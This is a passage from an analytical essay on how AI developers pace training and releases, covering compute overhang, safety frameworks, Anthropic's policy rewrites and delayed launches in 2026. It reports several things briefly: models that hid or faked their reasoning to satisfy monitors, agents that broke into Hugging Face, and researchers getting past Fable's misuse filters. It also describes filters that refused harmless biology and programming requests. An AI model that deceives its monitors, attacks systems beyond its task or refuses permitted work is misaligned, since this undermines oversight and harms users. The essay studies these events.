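| Neither | 1× | 12 months |

Without a pause, developers that trained a new model every six months would make steps of about 4×. In the first row, which is the case the argument describes, they replace two of these steps with one jump of 15× and end up where they would have been anyway. If only methods improve, the first step after the pause is smaller than usual, and the pause delays AI by more than half a year.

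A real pause would fall somewhere between the rows. Researchers find many of their methods by training large models, so progress on methods would slow. Chipmakers would also build fewer chips if their biggest customers needed fewer. Even with the full jump, safety researchers would have had an extra year to study the existing models.

Overhangs can certainly happen, as the jump from the first transformers to GPT-3 showed. That jump did little harm, but the models were weak.

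The usual reply is that AI companies themselves cause much of the growth in chip supply. In early 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chipmaking. A reader of the LessWrong post asked why someone who worried about an overhang would do that, and suspected that the argument was a justification for something Altman wanted to do anyway. OpenAI's later commitments of about $1.4 trillion make the question more pressing. A company that took the argument seriously would want to train on existing chips and be wary of paying for more. OpenAI could answer that rivals would buy the chips if it didn't, but that would make competition its real reason for hurrying.

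Another reader pointed out that building AGI early might increase the overhang. In 2023 developers were spending far less on training than they could have raised, so if they had built AGI then, they could have multiplied its computing power soon afterwards. An early start reduces the overhang only if developers are already using most of the computing power they could get.

Paul Christiano, whose work Anthropic drew on for its first safety framework, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting global pause would reduce risk significantly if it also covered the production of some kinds of hardware. A pause on large training runs in the West alone, while chip production continued, would have "more ambiguous" effects. The table is consistent with this view. The overhang argument is a good objection to a pause that lets chips pile up and then ends all at once,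 but a weak objection to slower growth in general.

### Anthropic's race to the top

In March 2023, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* to explain why its founders, who had left OpenAI partly over safety, were building the same technology. The founders expected AI to have a very large impact, perhaps within a decade, and believed nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe. They argued that some dangers might appear only in models close to human ability and that researchers would need such models to study them, so a safety-minded company had to work at or near the frontier.

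The founders accepted that this could speed up the field. They wrote that Anthropic generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". They also wrote that if nobody can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic's job would be to prove it and raise the alarm.

The race to the top is the second half of the argument. If Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable, others may copy it, and the whole industry becomes safer. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

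There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. But companies copy easy measures more readily than burdensome ones, and a framework is little burden until it forces a company to stop.

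In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. If Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to match them does little to make up for the extra speed. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place. This is a strong argument against Anthropic needing to lead, but a weaker one against it being near the frontier at all.

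Anthropic's position has changed since 2023. Several people say employees told them the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it now sells some of the most capable models in the world. Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

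### What other leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Time* in January 2023 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". At Davos in January 2026 he said he would prefer a somewhat slower pace, and that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. With that condition, the statement commits him to almost nothing, but it suggests that he sees rivals as the reason for Google's pace.

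Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month. He said in June 2025 that he had held back on AI for years before deciding that it would happen with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. In September 2026, Hassabis and Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Unlike Altman and Amodei, he was making an investor's argument, in which moving too slowly is mainly a danger to Meta.

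Chinese executives have said less about when they would slow down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Liang's statement fits the earlier finding that chips limit the speed of Chinese developers more than caution does.

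### Promises to stop

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so the strength of its promise depends on its safety framework.

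The three best-known frameworks work differently:

| | What would trigger a halt | Who decides | If a competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | "High" capability blocks release until safeguards are adequate; "Critical" capability can also halt development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
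| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model that reaches a critical capability level needs an approved safety case before general release | Internal Google councils | Google's own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them |
| Anthropic (2026) | A highly capable model, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic may continue, but must explain why |

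Google DeepMind's framework mostly controls deployment and contains no automatic halt to training. The company reviews safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This matters for pace because a rule that covers only release would not restrict recursive self-improvement.

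OpenAI has a high threshold for halting AI that improves itself. A model reaches this threshold, called Critical in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Under the second test, OpenAI could progress four times as fast as in 2024 without having to stop.

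#### The competitor clause

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also added a clause that allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

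The reasoning works fairly well for misuse, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little additional harm if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because a second system that might escape its developer adds to the danger, however careless the first developer was.

OpenAI wrote the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only requires the company to stay more careful than the least careful developer. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. If the first two have such a clause, they could drop to just above 3 and still be more careful than the third. The requirement not to raise overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

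### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example of how a promise to stop can change. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model failed the tests and the required security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock away its weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

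In the first version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It allowed an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What rivals' behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outran its safeguards | Almost nothing, outside an extreme emergency |
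| October 2024 | Whenever it could not keep risks at acceptable levels | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 onwards | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Whether the promise to delay applies at all |

In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it broadened the emergency exception into a clause about competitors. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

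Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements it might relax if rivals were careless, but since the 2026 rewrite it starts with looser ones and will tighten them if rivals are careful or if it is well ahead. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now treats security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models as a recommendation for the whole industry.

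#### When the new promise would apply

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective compute that would normally grow 9× in a year grows about 81× instead.

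The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. In either case, Anthropic would delay development and deployment until it met the required standard, but under the first promise it could resume sooner if it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

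Neither condition seems likely to be met soon. Leads last only a few months, so clear evidence that nobody is close would be rare. The second promise no longer holds if even one competitor is reckless, or is so secretive that Anthropic lacks evidence about its safeguards. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, which is a close race among companies of mixed quality.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks from other developers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This is a real check, but Anthropic can still go ahead if they approve.

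#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

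Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a more detailed defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. The old policy therefore gave the staff who assess risk a bad incentive to conclude that a model had *not* crossed a threshold.

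Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A company that stopped when the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm.

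These are good arguments against the old thresholds, but they don't all support the new policy. If staff had a motive to understate risks, Anthropic could have given the decision to outsiders instead of removing the consequence. And Anthropic could have foreseen the difficulty of pausing alone when it promised to do so in 2023.

#### The critics' reading

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic broke its promise, though it was right to admit that it would not keep it. Much of the dispute is over how firm the promise was. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to abandon them. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had publicly scolded a critic for failing to see how clear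 the conditions for a pause were.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic wrote that a developer hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a defensible reading of the text, but people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it would reasonably have understood that the lines would stay in place.

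Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, which would be the opposite of a race to the top.

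### What a statement can prove

Both caution and urgency can be good for business. A company that warns that AI may be catastrophic also signals to customers that its product is powerful, reassures regulators and attracts staff who care about safety. Talk of a race appeals to investors and to governments worried about China. This makes it hard to learn much about a company's intentions from whether it emphasises caution or urgency.

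A promise to pause is weak evidence that a company will pause if the promise is easy to make. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all companies would pause when the time came. If 90% of those companies promise to pause, but so do 80% of the others, a promise raises the chance that a company will pause only from 50% to 53%. If the promise were hard enough to make that 60% of the companies that would pause made it and only 20% of the others did, it would raise the chance to 75%.

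Changes to a promise can be more informative than the promise itself, because a company has little reason to remove a commitment it never expects to matter. Anthropic's rewrite suggests it thought the old policy might soon force it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. OpenAI's competitor clause suggests it, too, could imagine its safeguards putting it at a disadvantage to competitors.

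California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those fines are small for these companies, and the requirement to follow what they publish may encourage them to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Companies can also do more than they promised. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Mowshowitz had written in April that an extended and costly pause by Anthropic would prove his scepticism wrong. The six-week delay is probably too short to show whether he was wrong.

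## When developers release or hold back finished models

A promise to be careful is easy to keep until a company has a finished model it could sell. Developers have had such models many times since 2019, and have waited anywhere from a few days to nearly two years to release them. They seldom announce when training ended, so for some models outsiders can measure the wait only from the day the developer first described the model or let its staff use it.

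| Model | Trained by | Launch | Wait | Developer's reason | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | At least 9 months | Fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI saw little misuse of smaller versions |
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, in the chatbot Bard | At least 22 months | Wrong answers and harm to Google's reputation | ChatGPT |
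| Anthropic's first Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year | Not wanting to speed up the field | Public models had nearly caught up |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | Safety testing | OpenAI judged the testing sufficient |

### Before and after ChatGPT

Holding back GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing, because the company had no products to sell. It published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August, while researchers at several universities studied how people might misuse them. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing time, so holding it back until November protected nobody. Caution explains the delay better than the desire for publicity that some researchers alleged, though the danger turned out to be small.

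OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. From 2020 it sold access through its own servers, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. Keeping the model on its servers let OpenAI cut off abusers and prevented competitors from copying the weights. Most restrictions on access since then have served both purposes, which makes developers' motives hard to identify.

Google had working chatbots long before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and announced LaMDA in May 2021, but let the public try LaMDA only in a small, restricted app. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, according to CNBC. Running costs mattered too. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary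 search. Google therefore waited mostly for commercial reasons, as it had a very profitable search engine to protect.

Anthropic had a different reason for holding back its first Claude. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than sell it, because it did not want to speed up progress. Its own researchers had access to the model throughout the delay. Anthropic was small and would have struggled to serve many customers, so the decision may have been easier than it looks. But it gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT, which probably makes this the most expensive delay any developer has chosen purely to avoid a race.

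OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022, then rushed to release it as a chatbot that November. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. In mid-November they told staff to turn the older model into a chatbot, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. Because the model already existed, the launch did little to change what AI could do, but it changed what other companies thought customers wanted.

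Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and opened Bard to the public less than four months after it. *The New York Times* reported that Google had planned a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that the manager in charge of reviewing AI risks had overruled her own team's finding that Bard wasn't ready. She said she had passed the team's concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. This is the best evidence from any case before 2026 that a rival's launch made a developer lower its standards.

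#### What the forecasters told OpenAI

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up AI development and lead rivals to lower their safety standards. In the model's system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model, OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

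OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters to predict how different launch plans would affect that risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months or publicizing it more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched it in March 2023 anyway. It published no estimate of how large the effect would be, and nobody can now test the prediction. ChatGPT had already started the rush by then, so another six months might have achieved less than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI noted that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity does little when people can easily try a striking new ability themselves.

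OpenAI would have needed some of the seven months before GPT-4's launch to turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant, regardless of the risks, so the delay was not all due to caution.

### Shorter tests

OpenAI's testing periods got much shorter after GPT-4. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company's staff and outside testers now had days to assess new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model, before its planned release, while another tester, METR, had three weeks. In 2024, *The Washington Post* had reported that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to keep a May launch date, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

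OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This defence is partly reasonable, because a developer that releases a slightly better model every two months can reuse much of its last assessment, whereas GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had tested before. But some problems take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. In 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview that late in the evaluation it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

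The evidence that competition led developers to bring particular launches forward is weaker. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January and a research agent two days later. But Altman had said before Christmas that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so at least that launch was on schedule. In December 2025 *The Verge* reported that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-5.2, planned for later that month, in response to a strong new model from Google. An OpenAI executive said the company had been working on it for many months. If both accounts are right, competition brought the release forward by a few weeks.

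Siegler wrote in August 2026 that Google had fallen behind again. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November. This pace fits a company trying to regain the lead, but it doesn't show that Google rushed its testing. Google could have tested related models together, and outsiders don't know how long it spent on each. It released one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users at first, even though the model had the top score on the firm's index. In March 2025, however, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety document for it.

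Developers delay some models because of technical problems. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. DeepSeek delayed a successor to R1 after failing to train it on Chinese-made Huawei chips, according to the *Financial Times*. Neither xAI nor the leading Chinese developers appear to have announced that they were keeping a finished model from customers for safety reasons. They may have done so without announcing it, but nothing suggests they did.

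### Claude Mythos and the wait for filters

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview began a series of much more cautious releases in 2026. In tests, and without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about. Anthropic's staff began using it widely on 24 February. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies and other organisations that defend or maintain important software, but did not offer it to the public.

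In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called the model of that name the first since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public entirely, though LaMDA and the first Claude were also withheld at first. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared what people might do with fluent machine-written text, whereas Anthropic had already seen Mythos break into software. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, so one of the clearest cases of restraint in 2026 did not result from a company's promise to stop.

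Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Its staff had gotten access to a model of this class 15 weeks earlier. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and has filters against misuse. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the same model with fewer filters, under the name Mythos 5.

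#### Did Anthropic really wait for the filters?

Anthropic's own account supports the common claim that it held back general release until its misuse filters were good enough. At the June launch, Anthropic recalled saying in April that it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It now considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

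The filters are separate AI systems that watch each conversation. When one detects a risky request, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers instead. Outside hackers tried for more than 1,000 hours but failed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress towards one in a short test.

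Anthropic's delay in releasing Fable is evidence of only limited restraint. The company had published no score that the filters had to reach, so it decided for itself when they were good enough. It also wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, so it shortened the wait by using crude filters. At launch, they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

Cost and scarce chips may have played a part as well. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which suggests that the earlier model was expensive to run. Anthropic was still short of computing power in June, when it planned to include Fable in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. It might not have been able to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April, even if it had wanted to. Anthropic also feared that rivals would copy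 its model. One of the new filters blocks attempts to collect Fable's answers to train rival models, and that filter was not ready in April either.

Later releases make it possible to separate these motives. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use, for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells the same underlying model generally as Fable 5.2. The two should cost about the same to run, so neither scarce chips nor running costs can explain why Anthropic restricts only one. They differ in their filters, and fear of misuse is the only obvious reason for that.

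OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, to defenders of critical infrastructure. Neowin contrasted the few companies Anthropic had chosen with the thousands of developers who were getting access to OpenAI's security tools. Both companies described their approach as defence. A wider release helps more defenders but also gives more people a chance to leak or abuse the tools, so the choice depends partly on how much more capable the model is than what attackers already have. OpenAI rated its models of that period one level lower than it later rated its next model, Astra.

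### Governments as gatekeepers

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The agencies would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covered. The law firm Taft says in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence.

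Ten days later, the government imposed a compulsory restriction anyway. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both new models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone three days after launch.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it no written details of its concern. The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company argued that if this justified withdrawing a model, nobody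 could release a new one.

Fable came back on 1 July after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* describes as part of the settlement. Government pressure caused the entire delay, since Anthropic had thought the model was safe enough to sell and said so throughout.

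The order also covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's own staff. Unlike most release restrictions of 2026, it took a finished model away from some of the people who could have used it for research. Anthropic has not said how much work it lost. Three weeks without the best model might have slowed its research more than going 15 weeks without public sales did.

#### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut off Fable. At the government's request, it first released the model to only about 20 partners, all reportedly approved by Washington (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The request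 was formally voluntary, but OpenAI knew from the Fable shutdown that the government could act against a company whose model alarmed officials.

*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared the model on 8 July after further testing, for which OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began the next day, 13 days after the chosen partners got access. OpenAI caused some of the total delay itself, because it had spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards before the preview. It disliked the rest of the delay, writing that a process like this should not "become the long-term default".

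In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He supported this provided that the rules were clear, and Anthropic complained that officials had issued the Fable order without a transparent legal process.

The US government finished its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an important gap, which is that the plan would exempt these open models. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading models, a 30-day review that covers only the leaders uses up a third of their lead. Developers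 would then have a new commercial reason to resent waiting, and attackers could soon get similar abilities from a model that nobody had reviewed.

Political control could also weaken the testing. Staff of the government's testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House also wants American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's institute tests them. If the launch date stays the same, this will leave less time for the British testers, who got furthest with Fable's filters.

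### Astra, the first "Critical" model

OpenAI's delay of Astra came closest to what its safety framework had promised. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a developer had publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

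OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra as well as its release. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and required automatic monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. The monitors follow the model's reasoning and actions, and can alert staff to stop it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the work it covered. A company that only wanted to look careful would not need to pay that, since customers can't see it. (OpenAI also paused some training.)

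On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The process had taken 25 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test built from known ways of tricking models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra also never tried to attack surrounding systems, while Sol without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of cases.

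These are large improvements, but about one trick request in twelve still got past the model, and OpenAI relied on further filters to catch those. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what result was good enough. A release within a month is consistent with quick and effective safety work, but also with OpenAI having already chosen roughly when to launch.

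OpenAI had political as well as safety reasons to delay Astra. Its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes how members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Still, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework already required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, long before it could have anticipated these events. A chip shortage does not explain the delay well, because a lack of capacity to sell Astra would not have required OpenAI to restrict its own researchers.

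### The models that outsiders have not seen

By November the question had changed from when to release the newest models to whether to do so at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills (2026) that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to sell. In internal tests the models were hard or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

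This account comes from unnamed people, some of whom want their employers to slow down, and Mills could not publish the test results behind it. The number of sources makes invention unlikely, but it doesn't show how often the models misbehave or whether every new model has the problem. Part of the account has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, so the company had at least one model with unusual abilities before customers could use it.

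Neither company denied the main point. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and six days later Amodei described a pause in general releases of its new advanced models. So far, the only evidence that safety is the reason comes from the companies themselves. The pause is also too recent for anyone to know what will end it.

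Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently and sell only products built with their help. This would prevent most misuse by customers. It would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else had, and their staff would still work every day with models they could not reliably control. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, for example.

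### Why withholding may not slow development

The case of Mythos Preview resembles the invented example of models A and B at the start of this subject. Anthropic's staff waited one day for the model, during an internal review, and its partners waited about six weeks. Anthropic never released it to the public. By June the company had finished a successor, which its partners could expect to be as good or somewhat better, and it put that on sale instead. Withholding Mythos Preview from general release for fifteen weeks had not stopped Anthropic from producing its next model.

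During those weeks, Anthropic's researchers could use a model most of their competitors could not. It's unclear how much this helped. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet its threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress, though it was less sure of this than it had been for any earlier model. METR later guessed that AI caused most of the company's acceleration by October, which suggests that internal models were helping a good deal by then.

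Withholding a model can also free chips for research, though the effect is probably small. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips for research and would need another 10% to serve the new model to customers. If it withholds the model and gives those chips to its researchers, they have about 17% more computing power. If the rate of discovery rises with the square root of computing power, as in the simple model of labour and chips used earlier, they find new methods about 8% faster. That gains them roughly two weeks over a six-month delay.

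Holding back a finished model for a very long time slows development, because the company loses sales and has no customers to find faults that its own testers miss. A short delay may speed development up slightly.

A delay has a clearer effect on rivals. They can't copy the model through distillation, and they feel less pressure from a product their customers have never tried. The forecasters expected holding GPT-4 for longer to have this effect, and the rush after ChatGPT's release shows the opposite effect. So a developer that withholds its best model may slow the industry while hardly slowing itself, which would increase its lead. It could use that lead for safety work, which is an argument for withholding, or it could keep going and use the lead to win the race.

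Withholding a model has less effect on rivals when the developer announces what the model can do. Anthropic published a long description of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, so competitors learned that such a model was possible. If Anthropic had kept those abilities secret, competitors would have known less about what to pursue, but defenders would not have known that they needed to hurry.

Holding back a model also keeps outsiders from seeing how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of that month. METR's estimates showed that a regulator or rival relying on public models would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

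When a company releases a model it had withheld, the public has to adapt to several advances at once, which Altman argued gradual releases would avoid. The company's own researchers, however, will have had access to the models in between.

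## What happens when one developer slows its own training and research

A developer that wants to slow down has to hold back its own training or research, because withholding a finished model does little to slow work on its successor. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced three such measures. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff from improving models to making them safer, and adopted a 14-day waiting period. These measures will probably delay the most powerful AI by a few weeks at most, because research continues throughout.

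### What stops and what continues

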